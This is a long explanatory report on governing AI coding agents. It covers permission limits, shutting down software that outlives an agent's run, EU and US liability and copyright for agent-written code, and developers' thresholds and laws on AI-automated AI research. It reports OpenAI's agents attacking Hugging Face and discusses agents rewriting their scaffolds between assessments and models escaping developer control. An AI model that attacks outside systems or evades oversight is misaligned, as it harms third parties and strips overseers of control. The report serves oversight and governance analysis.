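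| Limit | Who or what enforces it | Setting for the orchard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The service that receives the request | Read weather data and add rows to one table | Wrong totals in that table |
| Network access | A gateway outside the agent's machine | Connect only to the weather service and the database | Misuse of those two services |
| Spending | The company that charges for the service | $50 a month, after which requests fail | $50 of waste and a missing report |

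Suppose a bug makes the rainfall program ask a paid weather service for the same reading 20 times a second, at one cent per request. The program would reach its $50 cap in just over four minutes. Without a cap, it could run up $43,200 in charges over a 60-hour weekend. The cap limits the loss even though nobody foresaw the bug or read the loop that caused it.

These limits hold only if the agent can't change them, so they can't be settings in a scaffold that it has permission to edit. Its credentials must also not allow it to create broader credentials. An operator has to treat everything a permitted service can do, such as running code or forwarding messages, as something the agent can do. Any endpoint that the agent writes may also let strangers use its permissions, as the successful attacks on BaxBench's back ends suggest.

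Narrow permissions also have drawbacks. An agent that can't reach a service it needs will fail at its task or ask for more access, and people who receive many such requests may start to approve them without much thought. Granting access for one task and then letting it expire helps keep permissions from accumulating.

Another advantage of resource limits over tests of the agent's behaviour is that they still apply after the agent rewrites its scaffold. For example, a database that rejected a request before the rewrite will still reject it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold between assessments goes unexamined.

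No permission system can distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones. The orchard's program needs permission to write rainfall totals, so the database will accept wrong totals as well as right ones, and someone still has to know what the program is supposed to do.

### Software that outlives the agent's run

Stopping an agent ends its control loop, but any program it has deployed is separate software and may keep running without a model.

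Suppose the orchard's manager asks the agent to set the watering based on the weekly rainfall total. The agent writes a program that runs at six every Monday morning on a rented server. The program calculates the total, looks up how much water the trees need and sends the difference to the irrigation controller. It needs an access key for the controller to do this unattended, so the agent saves the key in a file on the server. The agent tests the program, reports that it works and finishes its run.

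In June, a rain gauge fails during a wet week. The program leaves out the missing days, treats the week as dry and waters soil that is already soaked. The manager closes the agent and cancels her subscription to the model. The following Monday the water comes on again, because neither step affected the server, the schedule or the key.

To shut the system down, an operator has to find and deal with several things:

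1. The access key. The operator should revoke it at the irrigation controller, since deleting the file would leave any copy in a backup or log still usable.
2. Temporary logins. Some services exchange a key for a pass that stays valid for hours after somebody revokes the key.
3. The scheduled job, including copies on other machines and any program that recreates it.
4. Programs that are already running, such as the rainfall server from the earlier example, and the settings that restart them after a reboot.
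5. Anything the program or the agent created with its access, such as further keys, accounts or rented machines.
6. The tool's entry in the agent's scaffold and any saved notes about it. If these stay, the next run may use the tool again or rebuild it.
7. Other programs that depend on the service, which may fail or act on old data once it disappears.

The operator should usually revoke the key first, because that cuts off every copy of the program at once, including any that nobody has found. Revoking the key is safe only if nothing important shares it. If the same key also opened the valves for frost protection, revoking it on a cold night could destroy the orchard's crop. Giving every program its own key avoids this problem and lets the operator see in the controller's records which program sent each command.

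The list is easy to work through for one program if somebody kept a record of what the agent deployed, and much harder for a thousand. The number of programs running at any time follows from a standard result in queueing theory:

N = λ · W

Here λ is the rate at which new programs go live, and W is the average time each one stays running. If a company's agents deploy 20 small programs a week and each runs for 50 weeks, the company will have about 1,000 running at once. If every program expired after four weeks unless a person renewed it, and people renewed none, it would have 80. Renewals would raise that number, but somebody would have recently decided to keep each renewed program.

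Keys can expire too. If the orchard's key lasted 30 days, a forgotten weekly job could open the valves at most five more times. This works only if a person has to issue the next key, because a program that can renew its own key will keep running for as long as the server does.

Reversing the effects is a separate task. A backup can restore overwritten readings, but it can't take water out of the soil or recall an email. In He and colleagues' data, a revert removes a change from the code but doesn't undo what the code did while running. When an action is hard to reverse, it makes more sense to limit it beforehand, for example by having the irrigation controller enforce a weekly water limit.

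### Can established software practice cope?

Very little of this advice is new. Security engineers were restricting permissions and revoking keys long before language models could write code, and human programmers have always left forgotten jobs running on servers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a tool people can keep under control. They expect it to spread slowly because organisations take time to change and are careful where mistakes have serious consequences. They think auditing, monitoring and restricted access can help people keep control without checking every output.

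Staged release is an example of how such methods work with code that nobody fully understands. Engineers first send a small share of users to the new version and watch for errors. If they see failures, they can return everyone to the old version without knowing which line was wrong. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and a new version fails on one in every 1,000. Full release would cause 100 failures a day. Sending the new version 1% of the traffic for three days would cause about three failures in total and give engineers a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

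Some of the evidence on agent-written code fits this view. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers reverted, and Demirer and colleagues found that the large increase in new code shrinks to a modest one by the time of release. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied also draw more comments. Reviewers are evidently still paying attention to many of them.

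Critics accept that the methods work but doubt that they will keep up with agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents carry greater risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. An agent can write, test and deploy a change before the person responsible has reviewed it.

Staged release becomes harder as the number of changes grows. If engineers start ten changes a day and watch each for three days, 30 are under observation at once. He and colleagues' growth rate of 3.1 times would raise that to 93. With more changes under observation, engineers take longer to work out which one caused an error, or whether two changes that are safe separately are harmful together. Automated monitoring can do some of this work, but people have to decide what it should look for.

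Unclear goals are the hardest problem for established practice to handle. Staged release detects crashes, delays and complaints. The orchard's watering program would cause none of these at first, because it runs as written and the controller accepts every command. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but might have asked the manager what to do about a broken gauge. An agent can ask too, if its instructions encourage it to. If it guesses instead, the manager may never learn that there was a choice to make.

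The established methods also protect only the organisations that use them, and companies disagree about whether they should. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from the Debian project and from OWASP, a software-security organisation, require a person to review every pull request. They also quote the opposite rule from StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A company could follow that rule and still keep much of its control through narrow permissions and expiring keys, which computers can enforce at any volume. Knowing what the software does depends far more on human attention, which no company has found an easy way to increase.

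He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of code that nobody reads. The developers in Newman and colleagues' study found two things most helpful: time and support from their organisation for reviewing, and more checking by code authors before they submitted a change. These measures need no new technology, but they take up some of the time the company hoped to save with AI.

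## Who is legally responsible for software an agent wrote?

Legal responsibility for a program usually falls first on the business that releases it, even if an agent wrote all the code and nobody at the business read it. Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. It is less clear whether the company that supplied the agent has to share the cost, and whether people harmed by the program can prove their case and collect any money.

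A hypothetical firm in Munich rents out electric bicycles, and its owner asks an agent for a booking app. The agent writes a phone app and the server behind it, tests both, and releases the app through an app store under the firm's name. The server checks that a customer has logged in, but not that the booking they ask for is theirs. Any logged-in customer can therefore read another customer's name, address and phone number by changing the booking number in a request. Somebody notices and uses a short script to download 3,000 records.

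### The leaked data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, puts most of the responsibility on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The hire firm is the controller here, regardless of who or what wrote the code. It must keep the data appropriately secure, and if it doesn't, customers can claim for distress as well as lost money.

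In a 2023 case about hackers who broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, and that fear of misuse can count as damage. The hire firm would struggle to defend code that nobody had looked at, although a record of thorough security tests might help. A simple test, such as logging in as one customer and requesting another's booking, would have caught this flaw.

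The hosting company is responsible for its own security, so it could be liable if it had left a backup open to the internet, but usually not for a check missing from the firm's code. The agent's provider doesn't take on GDPR duties towards the firm's customers just by supplying the tool. It may have some duties if the agent handled those customers' records, for example while repairing a live database.

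### When a fault injures someone

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives people another route to compensation. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use only for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. Privacy breaches, including leaks, and purely financial losses don't trigger liability on their own.

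Suppose the app also controls how the bicycles charge, and a coding error makes a battery overheat, burning a customer and damaging their flat. The Directive covers both the burns and the damage to the flat. The customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

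The Directive it replaces dates from 1985 and left doubt about whether software was a product. The new one explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or puts their name on it. The hire firm had the app made and put its name on it, so the firm is the manufacturer even though no employee wrote any code.

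The definition also includes a business that makes a product for its own use. If the orchard's watering program ran in the EU and flooded a neighbour's house, the orchard could be liable as the program's manufacturer, even though it never sold or gave the program to anyone.

A manufacturer cannot escape liability just because nobody read the code. It can do so by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the firm itself knew, but an ordinary test would have revealed a missing temperature limit. Manufacturers can sometimes also argue that a defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if it came from software under their control. The firm would therefore still be liable if the agent had introduced the error in an overnight update.

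Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries had published drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

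Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new release. Unless other safety rules set the threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or makes the product more hazardous. An agent that keeps rewriting an old app could cross that threshold without anyone at the firm noticing.

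The UK may adopt similar rules. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI systems as products, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that the Commission doesn't expect to publish a final report until late 2027.

### Can the agent's provider be liable too?

Legal responsibility is clearest if the finished app uses the provider's model, for example to answer customers' questions, because the model is then a component of the app. If a defect in the model made the app defective, the provider and the hire firm could each be liable for all of the customer's loss, and whichever paid could seek a share from the other.

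In the battery example, the agent wrote the code and had no further part in the app. The customer would have to argue that the agent was a defective product because it wrote dangerous code. The Directive gives this argument some support because it counts AI systems as software and requires courts to consider how people can be expected to use a product. A provider can easily foresee that small firms will release code without reading it. A warning to check the output isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

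There are also good arguments against the claim. The Directive doesn't treat source code by itself as a product, so the customer couldn't simply call the agent's output the provider's defective product. The provider could argue that an agent can make occasional mistakes and still be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and that the firm's decision to release untested code was the real cause of the harm. How courts will weigh these arguments is uncertain.

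| | The leaked records | The battery fire |
|---|---|---|
| Hire firm | Yes, as controller | Yes, as manufacturer |
| Agent's provider | Only if it handled the data and broke its own duties | Possibly, if the agent itself was defective |
| Hosting company | For failures in its own security | Only if a defect in its own service contributed |
| App store | Usually not | Only in narrow circumstances |

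Under the Directive, an app store that sells other companies' products is liable like a distributor only if shoppers would reasonably think that the store, or someone acting under its authority, was the supplier. Even then, it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible business in the EU within a month of the injured person's request. The store could easily do this because the hire firm's name is on the app.

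### What the customer has to prove

Few customers could explain why a battery controller failed. If a customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose its evidence, including documents it must compile for the case. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

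An expert can read the battery program's code or run it at different temperatures, even if nobody did so before its release. The customer also doesn't have to show how the error got there, because liability doesn't depend on fault. The firm needs that information more if it wants the provider to share the cost, but it may not have kept a record of the agent's session.

A&O Shearman explain that Germany's new act lets courts order third parties, including software providers, to disclose evidence. A judge might therefore order the agent's provider to hand over its logs. But third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and if they withhold evidence, the court doesn't presume that the product was defective.

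The draft law did not include this power. At a hearing in April, described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Felix Methmann of the German consumer federation criticised the omission. He also wanted customers to have a right to evidence before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany had the authority to extend disclosure to third parties. He saw little practical need for a right to evidence before a lawsuit, because he thought firms would often share evidence voluntarily to discourage hopeless claims. After the hearing, Parliament extended disclosure to third parties.

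### Reporting and fixing security flaws

The Directive covers compensation after someone has been harmed. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to make connected products secure and keep them secure. The Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. The hire firm is therefore a manufacturer under this Act too, and Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* confirms that small firms are not exempt.

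The Act covers a phone app together with any server or API that its maker provides and that the app needs in order to work. It doesn't cover software that people use only through a browser. If the Munich firm had asked for a booking page instead of an app, the same flaw on the same server would fall outside the Act, though the GDPR would still apply.

| Form of the software | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
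|---|---|---|
| Phone app and the server it needs | Covered | Covered |
| Booking page used only in a browser | Covered | Not covered |
| Tool that a business makes and keeps for its own use | Covered | Not covered |
| Open-source code shared outside any business activity | Not covered | Not covered |

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Under the European Commission's guidance, the time limit for reporting starts when the firm is reasonably certain, after an initial check, that this has happened, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. If a well-meaning researcher had found the booking flaw and nobody had exploited it, the firm wouldn't have to report it under the Act.

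If the owner confirms the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday, an early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. An owner who has never seen the code would probably need the agent or a hired engineer to explain the flaw in time.

The firm submits its reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the first version has no API. A company whose agents release dozens of apps can automate its internal checks, but it must still enter each report through the website.

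The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess and document the security risks of each product, and handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. They will also have to take care when they include other people's components. Agents often choose those components themselves, as Cursor's agents did when they built a browser. If an agent adds a free library to the booking app, the hire firm will have to check that the library doesn't make the app insecure.

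The Act doesn't require a person to read the code, so a firm could meet many of these duties with tests and other agents. But the firm may have to maintain an app for five years, even if it took only an afternoon to make. Poor maintenance could also make a later injury claim easier to prove, because under the Directive a court presumes a product was defective if it didn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

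According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, products placed on the market before December 2027 are subject to the Act's main duties only if someone substantially modifies them. An agent that regularly redesigns an app could trigger these duties for its owner too.

### When the app is itself an AI system

Under the EU's AI Act, software written by an agent is an AI system only if the running program infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A booking app that follows fixed rules about dates and prices doesn't do this. It would become an AI system if it used a language model to answer customers or a trained model to predict who will miss a booking.

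A program with fixed rules doesn't become an AI system under the AI Act just because an agent wrote it. The Act's introductory text excludes programs based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of an AI system. An agent isn't a natural person, so, read literally, that exclusion wouldn't cover the hire firm's app. But the app would still have to meet the definition to count as an AI system, and fixed rules work the same way whoever wrote them.

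### Negligence and contracts in the United States

If the hire firm were in the United States, its customers would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm the law recognises. A well-known rule of thumb comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

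B < P · L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a test of whether customers can see one another's bookings costs $50 and would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the test costs, so a reasonable firm would run it. Courts rarely use real numbers for this, but the example shows why a firm could be negligent for skipping a cheap test even if nobody expects it to read every line of code.

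Harm may be harder to prove than carelessness. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who seek damages in federal court must show concrete harm, and that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough. A customer whose address leaked but who can't show that anyone misused it might therefore get nothing.

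No American court appears to have decided a case about harm from code that an agent wrote. The nearest precedents concern chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. The ruling was preliminary and did not establish that the company was liable.

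The hire firm could try to recover its losses from the agent's provider, but the contract will probably make that difficult. Providers commonly supply coding agents "as is", make the customer responsible for checking the output, and cap their own liability. If the cap were one year's fees and the firm paid $100 a month, it could recover at most $1,200. Some providers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover security flaws.

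These terms bind the firm but not its customers, who never agreed to them. In the EU, no contract can remove an injured person's claim under the Directive.

### Who owns code that no person wrote?

A firm can be liable for code it doesn't own. US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A year later, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The case didn't settle how much a person who uses AI as a tool has to contribute to count as the author.

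The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report on copyright and AI that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. People can still hold copyright in the parts they write, and in the creative choices they make when selecting, arranging or modifying the AI's output. The hire firm's one-sentence request would probably give it no copyright in the code. An engineer who designed the program's structure and rewrote parts of it would have a better claim, at least to those contributions.

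Providers' terms often transfer any rights in the output to the customer, but they can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. A competitor who lawfully obtained the hire firm's code might then be free to copy it. The firm could keep its server code secret and use contracts to restrict people who receive a copy, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Open-source licences have a similar weakness, because conditions such as a requirement to share changes normally depend on the threat of a copyright claim.

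The agent may also have copied code that someone else owns. Ding and colleagues found that one of Claude Opus 5's programs overlapped almost completely with the original project. In the United States, a firm can infringe copyright without knowing it has copied anything, so it could owe damages to another programmer even if it has no rights in its own app.

### Records of who or what wrote the code

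Git records a name with each change to a program's code. Whoever sets up an agent can choose that name, so the agent's work may appear under an employee's name. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a software bill of materials, which lists the libraries a product contains. This list doesn't have to show whether a person or an agent wrote the rest of the code.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre has published a related concept paper on how organisations can identify agents, control what they may access, and link their actions to the people who authorised them. Records of those links would help the hire firm find out which agent changed the battery controller and who had given it permission. But they wouldn't determine who pays, or show that the person who approved a change understood it.

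App stores already require a named person or business for each app. Under its review guidelines, Apple rejects apps made with a commercial app-generation service unless the provider of the app's content submits them directly. The hire firm, not the company behind the generator, would have to submit the app. Apple also generally prohibits apps from downloading code that changes what they do, which restricts apps that build other apps on the phone. It allows small web-based programs inside an app but holds the app's developer responsible for them.

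### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, and nobody else is a better candidate for blame. The argument is about moral blame, but people often apply it to the law too.

EU law already closes this gap for most commercial software, because liability doesn't depend on anyone being at fault. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The hire firm has even less excuse, because its app follows fixed code that somebody could have tested.

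Identifying the responsible firm doesn't guarantee that anyone gets paid. If a court awarded each of the 3,000 customers €100 for the leak, the firm would owe €300,000. If it had €20,000 and no insurance, each customer would get less than €7. Many wouldn't sue over €100, although consumer groups can sometimes bring one case for everyone. The Directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for people injured by defective products when the liable business can't pay. At the German hearing, the consumer federation suggested an industry fund if such cases prove common, like the one that protects travellers when a tour company fails.

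Other claims fail because there is nobody to pursue. An anonymous developer can publish an agent-written program and disappear, and a hobbyist who shares open-source code for free is outside the Directive. Agents make it easy for people with no company, insurance or legal knowledge to release software, so both situations may become more common.

The current rules also place most of the cost on the business that is often least able to prevent the harm. The hire firm can test one app, while the agent's provider could make the agent check permissions in every app it writes. If contracts and uncertain law protect the provider from most claims, it has less financial reason to make that change, though it could still lose customers to a rival whose agent writes safer code.

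## What rules apply to AI systems that help build AI systems?

A company that uses agents to build its next model mostly follows rules it wrote itself. The European Union and California require the largest developers to assess and disclose serious risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. Some of these duties apply even to models that nobody outside the company can use. But none of these laws limits how much of the research a company may give to agents, or how quickly one model may help build the next.

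The laws that could make the Munich bicycle firm pay for its app do little to regulate AI systems that help build other AI systems. The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation after a product has harmed them, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products put on the market. An agent that improves a training program may injure nobody, and the company using it may not put the resulting model on the market for months. The Indian Express reports that three models Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in November.

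### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each name a level of automated AI research that calls for stronger safeguards. The table uses OpenAI's version of April 2025, Anthropic's of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What follows | Has a model crossed it? |
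|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Tighter security | OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced it |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced it |
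| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause | Security research, logging, alignment tests and outside review | Yes, by expectation, in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use | Not by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |

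People inside each company make the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes recommendations to senior management. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They need approval from both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being risky too.

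A company could meet Anthropic's threshold if AI had sustainably doubled the pace of its research, but its research would have to go five times as fast as in 2024 to meet OpenAI's Critical test of speed. OpenAI's High level, which is based on a mid-career engineer, is easier to reach. OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", but it hasn't published a measurement of how far that is from a mid-career engineer.

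*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. The article also points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 included outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. This omission is serious because OpenAI would lose time and money if it found that a model had crossed the line.

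A dispute about OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities shows how little outsiders can infer from a published definition. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. The company then strengthened its safeguards at every stage of training. So a threshold can change how a company develops a model before release, at least when the company decides that the threshold applies.

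### How Anthropic's threshold works

Anthropic's test is the most precise of the three, and it has still caused a good deal of trouble. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If capability-relevant resources normally grow by a factor G each year, and progress runs a times as fast, a year's growth is

G^a

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so G is 9. Doubling the pace squares G, to 81. METR's 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8. In this example, those values give 27 and about 470, which fall on either side of the threshold.

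Given this uncertainty, two accurate statements can give different impressions. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models hadn't crossed the threshold, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it, according to a post of hers quoted by thezvi.

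Anthropic has also revised the definition twice this year. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). In July it added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. If research becomes twice as hard and agents make it twice as fast, the pace stays the same and the threshold isn't met, although the company could no longer keep up that pace without its agents. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may simply continue. A company could therefore depend on agents whose work its staff no longer understand without meeting the threshold.

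Anthropic's use of a forecast in its November decision makes sense, because benchmark scores show faster research only after the models exist. But Zinner notes that the company hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and test its models' behaviour and safeguards more thoroughly. It had already finished one part on 6 October, when its automated search for ways around its biological weapons safeguards met its goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

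The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risks are contained. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have a comparable model have good safeguards and its own are worse. Otherwise it promises only to consider a pause seriously. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That concern is reasonable, but the companies have little reliable information about one another's safeguards, so both commitments may rarely apply.

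The new status requires outside review of any risk report with important redactions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and receive a nearly complete text. They can publish their disagreements, including those about what Anthropic removed, but can't overrule the company.

### What the law requires inside the laboratory

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

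A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including the risk that people lose control of it. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider.

The Act is less suited to internal research. It applies mainly to models on the EU market and excludes research and development before a model reaches that market. Its introductory text also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the rules if it isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that plans to sell a model will have to assess it before release, but it is debatable how far the Act applies to a model that never leaves the laboratory.

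California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

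The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one of several listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A sudden doubling in the speed of research doesn't meet this definition by itself. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that may spend far more on a single training run.

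| Law | What it adds for internal use | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment before release; unclear for models never released | In force |
| California, SB 53 | A published framework and regular summaries to the state | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Outside audits | From 2028 |

These laws let companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that it contains no binding terms on internal deployment. California can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies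 a reason to promise less.

The laws also leave a gap because they use the amount of training to decide which models they cover. An agent that improves its scaffold adds no training, so it could become much better at research without the laws covering any more models.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

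Since October, the changes have come mostly from Anthropic. It has started working with evaluators inside the company, and its chief executive's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for a federal law. A federal law could also weaken state laws. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden large parts of state law, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure that passing it would have been better than doing nothing. He reports that Amodei now opposes broad limits on what states can do (thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

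### Publishing the numbers

OpenAI wants the law to make AI companies track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Its November report is an example of what they might disclose, including how much researchers use agents and how often the agents finish research tasks. The report also tracks documented effort on safety, which rose 77% between January and September. A regulator could compare that figure with the growth in capabilities research to see whether safety work was keeping up.

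Disclosure burdens companies less than a delay would, and it helps people on both sides of the argument. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that agents do much worse on real research than popular forecasts imply. He largely leaves Anthropic out of the comparison because it has published less detail. If every company had to report the same measures, he and the people he criticises could at least test their views against the same evidence.

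The companies would still be assessing their own work. A company could raise its success rates by changing the classifier that determines success or the tasks that researchers delegate. A rule would need common definitions and somebody with access to the underlying records. It would also have to specify who sees which information, since Anthropic fears that publishing the causes of its speed-up would help others go faster. Sharing those causes with a regulator or an evaluator and publishing only the totals would address most of that concern.

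### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026) argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that safety work needs time to catch up with capabilities. He proposed, among other measures, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, they would have continuing access much like an employee's, including to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality rules.

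Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during its 11-week study of the company. An evaluator with year-round access to the company could watch a training run from the start and ask about a decision before anyone had revised the record of it.

An evaluator who can only publish has limited power, though, especially if the company can remove the most important evidence. Under the November proposals, government agencies or licensed organisations would also test models, and regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This would be a much bigger change than anything in the state laws. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested in September that the companies' voluntary policies might have to become mandatory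 standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved, according to Kumari (2026) in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Regulators could do that by basing a company's duties on how capable its models are, but they would then need a reliable way to measure capability.

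### Slowing the loop

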